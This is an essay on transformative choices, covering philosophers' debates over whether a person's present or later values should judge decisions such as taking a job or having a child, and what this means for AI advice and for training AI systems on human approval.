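# Transformative choices: whose endorsement counts when a decision changes the person who judges it

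## The problem: a choice that changes the person who judges it

A transformative choice is a decision that changes the values of the person who makes it. Standard examples are emigrating, joining the military and having a first child, but taking a new job can be one too. Someone facing such a choice may reject an option beforehand and approve of it afterwards, or the reverse, and it is not obvious which judgment should count. Philosophers have worked on this question since at least the 1980s. The question now also matters for AI, because developers shape AI systems largely by asking people what they approve of, and people ask those systems for advice.

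A schoolteacher in a small town has an offer from a consulting firm in the capital, and she asks an AI assistant whether to accept. She now cares about her evenings with her family and the pupils she has taught for years, and not much about money or winning. Two of her friends went into consulting. Both came to love the pace and the competition, and now find their old lives a little small. She expects the same would happen to her. If she goes, she will probably be glad she did, for reasons that don't move her today. But if she stays, she will become more attached to the town and the school, and will probably be glad of that too. What should the assistant tell her, and how could anyone check a year later whether it had advised her well?

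### What changes, and what counts as approval

The current vocabulary for this subject comes from the philosopher L. A. Paul's 2014 book *Transformative Experience*. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) distinguishes two kinds of change. Epistemic transformation happens when an experience teaches a person something she could not have known without it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of durian, a fruit whose taste no description conveys to someone who has never eaten it. Personal transformation happens when an experience changes a core preference, and with it what the person cares about or how she defines herself. Tasting durian for the first time rarely does this, but the consulting job may well transform the teacher in both ways, because she cannot know what the work is like from the inside and it will change what she wants.

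Paul reserves the term "transformative experience" for cases where both changes occur. Marcus Arvan's entry in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics* (2020) uses it more loosely, for any experience that radically alters a person in some respect. The looser sense suits questions about advice, because a change of values is enough to cast doubt on the person's later verdict, even if they could foresee everything else.

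Endorsement means a person's considered approval of a decision. It differs from liking the result and from going along with it. The teacher might enjoy consulting and still think, on reflection, that she should have stayed, or she might carry on with it only because the school has filled her old post. An adaptive preference is one that a person forms or alters in response to a narrowed set of options. If she stopped wanting to teach because every school within reach had closed, her new indifference to teaching would be an adaptive preference. (Arvan's definition is narrower: a preference that is objectively worse for the person, yet rational for her to have in her circumstances.)

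Writers on these cases often speak of an earlier self and a later self, meaning one person with the values she holds before the decision and the values she holds after it. The philosophical paper *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* states explicitly that talk of "selves" is a convenience and implies no theory of personal identity.

### Big decisions

The problem is older than Paul's book. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Big Decisions* (2006) compared decision theory, the formal account of rational choice, to Newtonian physics, which holds for middle-sized objects but fails for the very small and the very large. Under decision theory, a person should multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the results for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. *Transformative choice and "Big Decisions"* (2021), an essay on the Oxford University Press blog, illustrates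 her three sizes of decision with grocery shopping. Planning the week's shopping is a medium decision, and the calculation suits it. Choosing among identical boxes of corn flakes is a small one, where there is nothing to deliberate about and the shopper simply picks. A big decision would change the shopper's whole outlook on food, including the preferences she uses to plan.

Ullmann-Margalit had worked out most of this two decades earlier, in *Opting* (1984/85), where she listed four features of a big decision:

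- It transforms the person's beliefs and values, and does so abruptly, where ordinary choices change people by slow accumulation.
- There is no way back, or none at a bearable cost.
- The person knows both of these things when she decides.
- The rejected option keeps a "shadow presence": she goes on measuring her life against the one she turned down.

Because of the third feature, someone who makes a string of small decisions, and sees only later that together they fixed the course of her life, has not made a big decision in this sense. Ullmann-Margalit called this drifting. She also set aside conversion, where the person feels that she has no real alternative.

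Her argument depends on what she called the rationality base, the beliefs and desires that a person reasons from. A rational choice is one that best serves the person's desires, given her beliefs. A big decision replaces part of that base, so in two years the teacher will assess her choice on a different basis than she does today. The 2006 essay calls such a choice "a gamble on one's future self". Ben-Menahem (2020), who quotes the line in *Changing one's mind*, asks whether the reasons of the earlier or the transformed person should justify the decision, and finds neither option attractive.

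A footnote in *Big Decisions* gives a clear example. A man hesitated to have children because he did not want to become boring, as all his friends had when they became parents. Eventually he had a child and became boring in the way he had feared, but he was happy and apparently approved of the person he now was. Ullmann-Margalit responds to the question of whether he chose rightly by asking, "Who is asking? Who is answering, and on whose behalf?"

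Ullmann-Margalit's one practical suggestion was to break a big decision into smaller steps. A scholar offered a chair in an unfamiliar country might teach there for a term, then spend a year there with the family, before deciding. This deals well with irreversibility but does less to settle who should judge the choice. She expected that by the end of such a trial the scholar would probably no longer see the decision as a big one, which could mean that the difficulty has gone away or that the scholar has already changed.

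### How AI systems learn from approval

Human approval shapes much of the behaviour of an assistant like the one the teacher consults. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the most prominent method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. People state which answers they prefer. From those preferences the developers build a reward model, a second system that gives any answer a number estimating how much people would value it. They then train the assistant to produce answers that get high numbers. The reward model is one kind of reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or step and stands in for what a person values.

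To get from choices to numbers, the developers need an assumption about how choices reflect values. The usual one, which goes by the name of Boltzmann rationality, allows for human error:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

Here P(c) is the probability that the person chooses option c, E[U(c)] is the value she expects from it, and β measures how reliably she picks what she values more. She chooses at random when β = 0, and picks the better option more often as β grows. If β is 1 and two answers are worth 2 and 1 to her, she chooses the better answer about 73% of the time. Developers can also use the formula in reverse to infer the values from many choices.

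The formula doesn't allow a person's U to change from one year to the next. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that most alignment methods (methods for making AI systems act in line with human values) treat preferences as static. They think this does little harm in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or solving maths homework, where people readily trade one value off against another and a single score can represent the result. It is more likely to do harm when an assistant helps someone over years, because that person's preferences may change.

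A second weakness of plain approval is that raters cannot check some answers. A rater who cannot follow a long proof or judge a treatment plan can only approve of what looks right, and training then favours answers that look right. An obvious repair is to use a more demanding standard and ask what the person would endorse once someone had explained the matter to her. Proposals for AI systems to follow "informed preferences" take this approach. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe them, the system aims at what a person would prefer if she knew more or, in a more ambitious version, at what she would come to want if she thought harder about what she values.

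The repair works when an explanation only adds facts. Suppose the teacher does not know that the firm expects its consultants to spend four nights a week away from home. The assistant tells her and she changes her mind, but the conversation does not change the values she judges by.

### Where the standard becomes ambiguous

An explanation can change what a person wants as well as what she knows. Suppose the assistant spends an hour describing, vividly and accurately, the satisfaction consultants take in being the quickest person in the room. By the end, the teacher wants that for herself. Her approval looks the same whether she discovered something that was already true of her or the conversation gave her a new desire.

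Even if the assistant explained the job neutrally, the job itself would still change her. "What she would endorse once it is explained" might then mean what she would say after the explanation but before the move, or what she would say after a year at the firm, when she would understand the work far better than any explanation could have allowed. The two verdicts can conflict, and more information will not always reconcile them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues distinguish preference change through learning or reasoning, where the later preferences are better informed, from change through drift, deliberate choice or transformation, where in their view the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones. In the second case, an appeal to informed preferences gives no reason to follow one set over the other.

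This makes possible a self-ratifying recommendation, which is advice that, once the person follows it, produces the approval that someone then cites in its favour. Paul's best-known thought experiment has this structure. Dracula offers you the chance to become a vampire. Every vampire you meet is delighted with the life, including a friend who had been put off by the idea of drinking blood and who now tells you that only a vampire can understand the value of being one. Paul wonders whether Dracula's kiss has twisted their desires. The vampires may all be sincere, but they would praise the life just as warmly if the bite did nothing except make people glad they had been bitten.

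### The three-self table

Option A is taking the consulting job, and option B is staying at the school. The numbers are illustrative, and each row gives the value that one self places on the two lives.

| | Option A: take the job | Option B: stay |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 5 | 6 |
| Self after A | 9 | 2 |
| Self after B | 3 | 8 |

The teacher currently prefers staying, by a single point. If she takes the job, she will come to value it at 9 and the life she left at 2, and she will probably see her old hesitation as timid. If she stays, she will value staying at 8 and the job at 3, and will feel relieved that she turned it down. Staying changes her too. Ullmann-Margalit remarked that a person who says no to a new life may not go back to quite the life she had, because the rejected option stays on her mind.

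Whichever option the teacher takes will therefore change her into someone who approves of it. If the developer surveys her a year later, she will be pleased with the advice whether the assistant recommended A or B. An assistant that tossed a coin for every user like her would have a perfect record in these surveys, so the developer can't use later approval to choose between A and B.

The fact that 9 is more than 8 breaks the tie only if the two later selves score their lives on a common scale. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* (2007) uses similar number grids without assuming a common scale. The numbers rank lives within a row, and comparing them across rows requires a further argument. In one case, a philosopher must choose between a teaching post in Oxford and life as a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life he ends up leading. Bykvist's grids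 have a row for each life the person might lead. The three-self table adds a row for the person who is still deciding.

In his other case, someone considering marriage knows that if he married, he would adopt exacting ideals of marriage, find that his own fell short and prefer to be single. If he stayed single, his standards would be looser and he would prefer to be married. The choice is self-frustrating, meaning that whichever option he takes, he will prefer the other. Swapping the numbers within each of the two lower rows of the table would put the teacher in the same position. After taking the job, she would value it at 2 and staying at 9; after staying, she would value the job at 8 and staying at 3. She would then regret following either recommendation, and the developer could learn no more from her regret than from her approval about which option was better.

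Bykvist also shows that "approval" can mean two different things. In his grids, a positive number means that the person favours a life, a negative number that she disfavours it, and zero that she is indifferent. Suppose that if she leads the first of two lives, she gives it 0 and the second −2, and if she leads the second, she gives the first 8 and the second 6. She ranks the first life higher whichever she leads, but she would be indifferent to the first while leading it and would favour the second while leading that one. Two plausible principles therefore conflict. On one, a life is good for a person if she favours it while she leads it. On the other, one life is better for her than another if she would prefer it whichever of them she led. A survey could run into the same conflict, since answers to "Are you glad of the life you have?" would support the second life and answers to "Would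 you rather have the other one?" would support the first.

### Four candidate answers

An adviser therefore has to decide whose endorsement to aim for. Another post on the Oxford University Press blog, about major life decisions, considers present values, future values and a compromise between the two. The idea of informed preferences suggests a fourth possibility.

If the earlier self decides, the choice is judged by the values the teacher holds when she makes it, and she stays at the school by 6 to 5. If the later self decides, it is judged by the values she will hold once she has lived with the result. A weighting of both gives each self some share in the decision. The last candidate is an idealised self, an imagined version of the teacher with fuller information and better reasoning, who appears in none of the table's three rows.

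## Becoming a parent: can the later judgement be known in advance?

The numbers in the teacher's table were illustrative, but someone deciding whether to have a first child needs real ones, including a value for a life she has never lived. L. A. Paul argues that she cannot get them. If so, her later self's verdict cannot guide the decision, because she learns it only after the choice is irreversible. Paul's critics think that other parents, surveys or, most recently, AI systems can supply much of the missing information.

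### Paul's argument

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, starts from a person who is free to have a child or not and has no moral reason that settles the matter. She decides as parenting guides recommend, by imagining what each life would be like for her and choosing the one she prefers. The argument against this method has four steps:

1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least an approximate value for each outcome of each option.
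2. In this choice, much of an outcome's value for her lies in what it is like to live it. Paul calls this its subjective value.
3. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of her own before she has one.
4. She therefore cannot put even an approximate value on parenthood, and cannot compare it with remaining childless.

For the third step, Paul borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She learns what red looks like only when she first sees something red. Paul adds that before Mary leaves the room, she also doesn't know whether red will delight or frighten her, or how strongly. The prospective parent is in the same position. Looking after a niece teaches her how to change a nappy, but it doesn't bring the hormonal changes of pregnancy and birth, or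 the attachment to a child of her own. Even if she correctly guesses that she will love being a parent, her choice isn't rational if it rests on a lucky guess.

The conclusion applies equally to declining to have a child. Someone who decides against parenthood because she thinks she would hate it has assigned a value to the same unknown experience, even though people often treat childlessness as the option they already understand.

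Paul argues that decision theorists' rules for choosing under ignorance don't help here, because they make up for missing probabilities, whereas the prospective parent is missing the values themselves. Under the maximin rule, for example, a person picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use this rule to choose the steak because she knows how good a decent steak is and how bad a chewy squid can be. But if she has never tasted Vegemite, listing "delicious" and "disgusting" as the possible outcomes doesn't help, since she doesn't know how delicious or disgusting it might be.

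Reuter and Messerli (2018), in *Transformative Decisions*, attack the second step. They ran a series of studies on what people take into account in transformative decisions, and found that what the outcome would be like often plays only a minor role. They also show why this matters for rationality, using a woman who gives 40% of the weight in her decision to her partner's wishes, 35% to money and 25% to what having a baby would be like. Her partner very much wants a child, which scores 1 for having one and 0 for not. Money is neutral, at 0.5 each way. Before she considers the experience itself, the scores are:

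- Child: 0.40 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.575
- No child: 0.40 × 0 + 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.175

The unknown experience can add at most 0.25 to either option. Even if all of it went to remaining childless, that option would total 0.425, still less than the total for parenthood, so she can rank the two without knowing what parenthood is like. This method fails once the experience carries more than half the weight, because its unknown value could then reverse any ranking.

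The weak point is that she has to set the 25% in advance. Paul argues that the experience may turn out so good or so bad that it outweighs everything else. A mother with severe postnatal depression may find that her daily experience matters far more than 25%. The studies show what people consider when they decide, but people may still be wrong about how much it will matter.

### When the values shift as well

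A change of values causes difficulty even when the person knows what the choice will bring. Pettigrew gives a simple case in *Transformative experience and decision theory*. Someone values time with friends above time with family, and knows that adopting a child would bring more time with family and less with friends. He also knows that adopting would reverse his ranking. His present values therefore favour not adopting, while the values he would have as a parent favour adopting. He has all the information he could want, but decision theory still doesn't specify which set of values he should use.

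In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of her 2014 book, Paul concludes that people facing such choices should ask whether they want to discover who they will become. A prospective parent can answer that question now, without knowing whether parenthood will be good for her.

Few philosophers have accepted this. Kauppinen, in *What's So Great About Experience?*, objects that finding out what a life is like cannot justify choosing it when much more important goods are at stake. *Transformative Experience*, Villiger's (2024) survey of the debate, collects three further objections. First, if the value of an unknown experience can outweigh every other value, it can presumably outweigh the value of discovery too. Second, it is unclear what kind of value discovery has. If its value lies in the experience of finding out, the person cannot know it beforehand, and if it lies elsewhere, it is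 one more of the considerations that Paul thinks insufficient. Third, when both options are transformative, a wish for discovery gives no reason to prefer either. For example, the teacher who would come to love whichever life she led could discover a new self in the capital or a more settled one in the town.

### What parents can report

The obvious way to learn about becoming a parent is to ask people who have children. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, defends this approach in two ways.

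Harman first denies that parenthood is as hidden as Paul supposes. She had a much younger sister, watched a close friend raise a baby and grew to love that baby herself. When she became a parent, it felt much as she had imagined. She argues that a woman cannot know in advance whether she will have an easy baby or a sleepless one, or whether she will suffer from depression, but it doesn't follow that she cannot know what each of these would be like. If she has been depressed before, she already knows a good deal about what depression would be like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, likewise argue that resemblances to familiar experiences often give enough partial knowledge for a reasonable estimate. Chang (2015), in *Transformative Choices*, doubts that strictly unknowable experiences are common. Villiger cites a meta-analysis that gives this side some support,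 in which people forecast their feelings about transformative outcomes no worse than their feelings about familiar ones. Both kinds of forecast may still be poor, but the result suggests that novelty doesn't make forecasting harder.

In a second argument, Harman grants Paul's claim that the experience is unimaginable. Suppose many people have opened a box, and all of them report an amazing experience unlike anything they had anticipated. They are all glad they opened it, and their lives look fuller to others. You can reasonably conclude that opening the box is worthwhile even if you have no idea what is in it. Similarly, Cecile, a woman who cannot picture a parent's devotion or exhaustion, can learn how valuable parenthood is from parents, and how valuable a childless life is from people who have lived one.

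Paul accepts that testimony is informative but thinks it incomplete, because people differ and the listener has to judge how far a report applies to her. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019) she describes the choice to become a vampire as one where gut feeling conflicts with expert testimony, and each comes with the assurance that you will be happy you followed it.

Harman acknowledges that parents' testimony can mislead. A mother who loves her child will reasonably be glad the child exists, even if her life would have gone better without children. (Harman had argued in 2009 that such gladness is a poor reason for a choice.) If such a mother tells Cecile that parenthood improved her life, she may only be expressing her attachment. Harman advises asking for reasons. A parent who can say what she gained, what she lost and what a life without children would have held gives better evidence than one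 who says she could not imagine being without her son.

This check works well if there is a fact about which life is better for a person, whatever she values. An experienced parent could then know that fact and pass it on. The check works less well if the answer depends on what the person values, because even a careful parent weighs the gains and losses by a parent's priorities. She may truthfully report that she lost most of her friendships and that it hardly matters. Cecile, who values her friendships a great deal, has learned from this how she would probably feel afterwards, but not whether that should decide her choice.

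### Betting on the values one might turn out to have

Pettigrew offers a more formal way to use other people's experience. If a person doesn't know how much she would value parenthood, she can treat this as one more uncertain fact. She lists the values it might have for her, assigns a probability to each, and works out the expected value. She needs to know how likely each value is, but not what any of the experiences feels like. In his example, 70% of a large random sample from her population put a high value on being a parent and 30% a low one. With no other evidence, she might adopt those percentages as her own probabilities. If "high" means 9 and "low" means 1, parenthood has an expected value of 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 1 = 6.6, which she can compare with the value she places on staying childless.

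Paul's objection, which Pettigrew quotes from her book, concerns authenticity. She argues that people want to make such choices by assessing their own preferences from their own point of view, and that someone who calculates from a survey replaces her own preferences with other people's. Paul shows how odd this could be through the example of Sally, who has always thought that a child would make her happy but decides against one purely because the statistics favour childlessness.

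Pettigrew answers that the survey is evidence about the chooser herself. She would stop relying on the 70% figure if she found out that the respondents differed drastically from her in every other respect, whereas someone merely deferring to the majority would have no reason to. This seems right, and it makes Sally's case much less troubling, since her lifelong expectation is also evidence and belongs in the calculation. But the respondents who know what parenthood is like are parents, and they score it by parents' values. The method therefore estimates how the later self would value the life. The present self's view of that life has to be included separately, which Pettigrew does with a weighted sum of the values a person holds at different times.

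Surveys have measured one part of this, how often parents regret having children. In 2016, pollsters asked a representative sample of German parents whether they agreed that, if they could choose again, they would not want children. According to Piotrowski (2021), in *How many parents regret having children*, 8% fully agreed and another 11% rather agreed. Piotrowski then asked a representative sample of 1,175 Polish parents aged 18 to 40 a yes-or-no question, whether they would become parents again if they could go back in time, and found a higher rate of regret than in Germany. Regret also varied with parents' finances and marital status, and with whether they had a child with special needs, so a prospective parent can adjust the average rate to fit her own circumstances.

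Even a perfectly adjusted rate of regret would not settle her decision, because she could not learn from it whether she will be one of the parents who feel regret. She would also need to know how many childless people would have been better off with children, and she cannot learn that from a survey of parents. Harman's point about attachment applies to the survey answers too. A low rate of regret partly reflects how much parents love their children, since a father who thinks his life would have gone better without children may still refuse to say that he would choose a world without his daughter.

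### "Better off, as judged by themselves"

Governments face the same problem when they influence people's choices. A nudge presents options in a way that makes people more likely to pick one, without removing any, such as by listing the healthy dishes first on a menu. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea, proposed that a nudge should leave people better off "as judged by themselves". Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, specifies that under this test a nudge is legitimate if the person would approve of it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, unlimited time to reflect and no errors of reasoning.

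Pettigrew then describes someone who prefers to remain childless and whom the government nudges into adopting. He bonds with the child, his values change as everyone predicted, and he is sincerely glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test because it gave him the values that lead him to approve of it, so it is a self-ratifying recommendation in public policy. Better information and clearer reasoning don't help, since he isn't making a mistake. The policymaker could also require his approval beforehand, but that would block the nudge by giving his earlier self a veto.

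In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) argues that the test is clear enough when people have settled preferences and need help acting on them, or when they lack self-control and would welcome a push. It gives no single answer when people would be content with the results of either of two different nudges, or when the nudge itself shapes their later preferences. Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, apply this to transformative experiences, where people might be happy with their choice either way. A government could nudge a couple towards or away from having children and, in either case, cite the couple's later satisfaction as justification.

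Paul and Sunstein suggest that welfare might settle such cases. A policymaker would ask which life would be better for the couple, rather than which one they would approve of. Paul and Sunstein acknowledge the problem of incommensurability, which is that the two lives may contain goods that no common scale can measure. For example, it is hard to say how many years of close friendship, travel and voluntary work equal the experience of raising a daughter.

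The appeal to welfare also requires a view of what welfare is, and each of the usual views raises a problem here. If welfare consists in getting what one prefers, we again have to decide whose preferences count. If it consists in feeling good, researchers can at least measure it. The research that Paul reviewed in 2015 was mixed, but in one large analysis of survey data no group of parents reported higher emotional well-being than non-parents. Harman replies that such studies measure the wrong thing, because parenthood is valuable for its depth and meaning, which have little to do with everyday happiness. If welfare consists in goods of that kind, someone has to decide which goods count and for how much. The original test was attractive because officials didn't have to make that decision for people.

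### Can an AI system supply the missing judgment?

Villiger (2026) argues in *AI-assisted rational decision-making* that an AI system would not enable Cecile to choose rationally, even though it could collect far more testimony than she ever will and match it to her more closely. He assumes for the sake of argument that the system is unbiased and draws correct conclusions from whatever data exist.

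The first obstacle is that the right data may not exist. A utility, like a temperature of "30 degrees", is uninformative until one knows the scale. Converting between two scales requires two shared points, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and Villiger sees no such points between one person's values and another's. Ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may use the words differently, and liking is only part of value. The system also can't infer the values from behaviour, as a film service does from viewing habits, because people who choose parenthood for the first time don't know what they are choosing either.

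A more promising design is the personalised patient preference predictor, which bioethicists proposed in 2024 for patients who are too ill to speak for themselves. It would combine data about similar people with the patient's own emails, blog posts and social media posts to predict which treatment the patient would want. Villiger asks what such a predictor could do for someone considering parenthood. The data might show that she watches many baby videos, but predicting anything from this requires a generalisation drawn from other people, such as that those who watch more baby videos tend to value parenthood more. The predictor could instead use a pattern from her own life, for example that she has usually ended up valuing the options she wrote about most warmly. But that pattern comes from past decisions about other things, and there is no reason to assume that it extends to an experience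 unlike any she has had.

Villiger presents this as a dilemma because the prediction relies either on other people's values about parenthood or on the prospective parent's own values about other things. If the two kinds of evidence disagree, she also has to decide which to trust.

Another approach is to simulate a person's future self. Developers could fine-tune a language model on her data to make a "digital twin", simulate the twin becoming a parent, and let her talk to the result. A chat platform called Future You already lets people explore possible versions of their future, though its developers do not present these as accurate predictions. Villiger doubts that even a much better twin would reduce her distance from the parent she might become. She would be talking to an imitation of someone who has had a child, and he sees no reason why this should work better than talking to an actual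 parent who used to be much like her. The twin's designers would also have to guess which child she would have, and much of how parenthood would change her depends on the child.

### Is an accurate prediction enough?

A strong reply to the dilemma is that a prediction's source doesn't matter so long as the prediction is accurate. A doctor forecasts a patient's recovery from other patients' records, and the forecast is still about this patient. Pettigrew's point about surveys also applies, since other people's values can be evidence about the chooser's own. Paul concedes that if a perfect physical duplicate of you had a child and told you what values to assign, you could use decision theory. She sets the case aside as science fiction, but an accurate predictor could supply the same values.

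Paul could still say that a choice made this way is not authentic. According to Villiger's survey, Paul's book implies this even for someone who miraculously knew the value of the outcome without imagining it. This objection gives a person a reason to want to reach the decision herself, but it doesn't show that the advice would be bad.

Villiger has another answer, which survives the reply. Suppose the predictor is accurate about everything, including how her values would change. It can then fill in the whole three-self table (the numbers are again illustrative):

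| | Have a child | Remain childless |
|---|---|---|
| Present self | 4 | 6 |
| Self after having a child | 9 | 3 |
| Self after remaining childless | 2 | 7 |

Although every number in the table is correct, she can't work out what she should do from the numbers alone. She also has to decide how much weight to give her future preferences against her present ones. That is a normative question, and Villiger points out that no prediction can answer it.

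But his conclusion that AI cannot enable a rational transformative choice is too sweeping, because sometimes the same option scores higher in all three rows. Suppose the predictor finds that this woman would regret becoming a parent, so that the middle row becomes 3 and 8. All three selves would then prefer that she remain childless, and an adviser could recommend it without deciding whose endorsement counts. An accurate forecast would be enough for her to choose rationally, and she could not easily have made it alone.

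The developer would still have to show that the forecasts are accurate, which is hard because each user lives only one of the two lives. If she has a child, nobody will observe the bottom row. Comparing parents with childless people helps only partly, because the two groups probably differed before they chose. A good record among parents is also easy to achieve. In the German survey, about four in five parents did not agree that they would choose differently, so a system that predicted no regret for every user would have been right about most of those who went on to have children. Villiger notes that a film service can improve its accuracy by showing people the same kind of film until they come to like it. A system that recommends parenthood would not need to do this deliberately, because raising the child would itself change the user's preferences.

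## Being glad afterwards: what later approval proves

People often settle a decision by asking whether they will be glad of it later. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, starts with an evening when she could work on a paper or see a film. She expects to be glad the next day if she works, so she concludes that she should. The same reasoning can lead to conclusions few people would accept when a choice will change the person who makes it, even though it looks sensible in this case.

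A person is "glad" of a choice, as the word is used here, if, all things considered, she prefers what happened to what would have happened otherwise. She can be glad in this sense without feeling happy.

### Three cases of the same form

A fourteen-year-old is thinking of having a child. She knows she would find motherhood easier when she is older, and that a child now would make it much harder to get a good education. She also knows she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. She concludes that she should conceive now.

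The parents of a deaf baby must decide whether he should have a cochlear implant, a device that helps deaf people perceive speech. They have deaf friends whose deafness shaped their characters and friendships, and who don't wish their own parents had chosen differently. If the parents decline the implant, their son will probably become a happy deaf adult. They will love the man he has become and be glad they declined, so they conclude that they should decline.

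In the third case, someone considers joining the army reserves in peacetime. He doesn't mind being called lazy, and he likes that he challenges authority. The army would make him tough and respectful of authority, and he would come to value both traits. He concludes that he should join.

Harman thinks that all three reason badly, though she admits that the recruit's argument may seem sound. She first rules out two simple explanations, that the later gladness is unreasonable or that it rests on false information. Someone who takes a drug that makes her delighted with her own terrible choices will be glad she took it, but unreasonably. An explorer who meets misleading evidence of a great discovery will be glad she set out, but only because she is misinformed. Dracula's bite might work like the drug. The young mother, by contrast, would understand her situation and could reasonably be glad that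 her child exists.

### Reflection for Desires

Harman suggests that a hidden principle, which she calls Reflection for Desires, makes the reasoning attractive. Under this principle, a person should prefer something now if she reasonably believes that she will reasonably prefer it in the future and that she won't then be in a "worse epistemic or evaluative position". In other words, she must expect to know at least as much as she does today and to judge value at least as well.

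With this principle, the fourteen-year-old can fill the gap in her argument:

1. She will later prefer to have conceived now, and this preference will be reasonable and will not rest on misleading evidence.
2. By Reflection for Desires, she should therefore prefer to conceive now.
3. So she should conceive now.

The principle applies only if she has already decided to conceive, because otherwise she can't predict that she will have the later preference. She can therefore use it to justify her decision but not to make it.

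Some philosophers accept a similar principle for beliefs. Suppose a forecaster somehow knows that by this evening, after studying more data, she will reasonably be 80% confident that it will rain tomorrow. She should already be 80% confident, because her later self is in effect an expert whose opinion she has received early. This works because beliefs always aim at truth, and the truth about tomorrow's weather doesn't change between morning and evening. If desires always aimed at what is best, a later desire would deserve the same deference.

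### An attachment that does not exist yet

Harman denies that reasonable desires always have this aim. Years later, the young mother may admit that her life would have gone much better if she had waited and had a different child. She still prefers the world that contains her son. She isn't wrong about any fact and she recognises what she lost, which answers the objection that love has distorted her judgement. Her love for her son makes her preference reasonable.

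At fourteen, however, she has no son to love, so she has no reason yet to adopt the preference that loving him will later make reasonable. Similarly, the parents love their baby, but they don't yet love the particular man he would become after twenty years of deafness. Whom they love changes between the decision and the later verdict, but they may learn nothing new and become no better at judging what is valuable. Harman concludes that Reflection for Desires is false.

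She extends the explanation from love to character. Someone who has lived through a terrible ordeal may reasonably not wish it away, because it made her who she is, but she could not reasonably hope for such an ordeal next year. Similarly, once the army has formed the recruit, he may be unable to identify with the man he would otherwise have been.

The philosopher Philip Pettit objected that Harman's examples refute the principle only for preferences that depend on love. She replied that once a general principle has failed, there is no reason to believe it in the remaining cases. Her reply seems too quick, because a narrower principle might have its own support. If army life taught the recruit something true about the value of discipline, his later judgement would be better informed, and he would have some reason to defer to it now. Harman's explanation works best where the person gains an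 attachment and learns little.

The paper was a good example because finishing it is better than seeing the film, which explains both why she should work and why she will be glad she did. Her gladness is therefore a sign that she chose well, although it isn't what makes the choice right. Harman calls it a defeasible reason, meaning one that further facts can cancel. Harman gives a partial list of such facts: the gladness is unreasonable, or it comes from misleading evidence, love for someone, or an inability to identify with the person one would otherwise have been.

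### Glad either way

A quicker objection to the fourteen-year-old's argument is that it implies both that she should conceive now and that she should not. If she waits, she will have a different child in her twenties, love him, and be glad she waited.

Harman agrees that this proves something is wrong, but she doesn't think it shows what the mistake is. The girl could retreat to a weaker conclusion that people often draw in such cases, that each option is reasonable because she would be glad of either. It is consistent to call both options reasonable, but Harman thinks conceiving now would be unreasonable because the girl's life would go so much better if she waited, and that an ordinary fourteen-year-old can see this.

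Another possible repair is to choose the option one would be more glad of. Harman's counterexample is Mary, who has four children, a career and barely enough money. A fifth child would leave her and the other four considerably worse off. She will be mildly glad of her prudence if she has no more children, but if she has a fifth, she will find the thought of that child not existing unbearable. She would be much gladder of the unwise choice, because love stirs stronger feelings than prudence. The same caution applies to the teacher who would value consulting at 9 after taking the job and teaching at 8 after staying. The extra point might show only that competition produces more intense feelings than contentment.

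The philosopher Caspar Hare argued for a simpler diagnosis, that nobody can justify an act by citing a fact that depends on her performing it. This handles all three cases, since the mother, the parents and the recruit would each come to approve only if they went ahead. Harman's answer to Hare depends on a principle that she discusses but doesn't settle. Under this principle, which adds regret to the test, a person should perform an act if she would reasonably be glad she did it and would reasonably regret not doing it. In a three-self table, both later selves would then prefer the same option.

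None of Harman's cases counts against this principle, because it doesn't apply to people who would be glad either way. But Harman suspects that it might fail in the reverse of the young mother's case. Love can make it reasonable to be glad of a poor choice, so perhaps some "reasonable aversion" could make it reasonable to regret a good one. Someone with this aversion would prefer not to have made the good choice, whether or not she made it, so the regret principle would wrongly rule it out. Hare's diagnosis could not explain why acting on her preference would be a mistake, because the preference would not depend on what she did. Harman has trouble finding an example. Torture seems promising, but someone who had to undergo it to save her child would hardly regret it afterwards. Both the regret principle and Hare's diagnosis survive unless somebody finds a convincing case.

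### The disputed premise about deafness

Harman assumes that it is worse to be deaf than to hear, because deafness closes off important possibilities and its benefits do not make up for them. She acknowledges that this assumption is controversial and says which of her conclusions depend on it.

She can refute Reflection for Desires with only the weaker claim that the parents are not required to prefer declining the implant. She also doesn't need the assumption to answer some deaf adults' argument that, because they are reasonably glad to be deaf, nobody should give implants to deaf babies. She thinks this argument fails because a preference can be reasonable once deafness has shaped someone's character without having been reasonable before. She does need the assumption for a more ambitious conclusion, that people can reasonably prefer an outcome that is worse in every way they should care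 about. The young mother's case can't establish this, because conceiving at fourteen was better in one way she should care about, namely for the child she has.

Howard (2015) argues in *Transforming Others* that deafness makes some possibilities harder to reach but opens others, which may be just as valuable. In Howard's view, parents who decline a cochlear implant for their child may have made the right decision by bad reasoning. Expecting to be glad afterwards is an equally bad reason to choose the implant. Whichever side is right about deafness, expecting to be glad of a decision doesn't justify making it.

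### Consulting every possible future

Howard is mainly interested in decisions that parents make for children, where people say "you'll be glad I did it". The philosopher Gerald Dworkin defended a version of this justification, describing parental authority as a wager that the child will eventually recognise the wisdom of the parents' restrictions. John Rawls gave a reason to be suspicious of it. He imagined a psychiatrist whose treatment, such as shock therapy, would make a patient abandon a philosophical belief and later endorse both the new belief and the treatment. The psychiatrist justifies the treatment by saying that the patient will be glad of it, but she will be glad only because he treated her.

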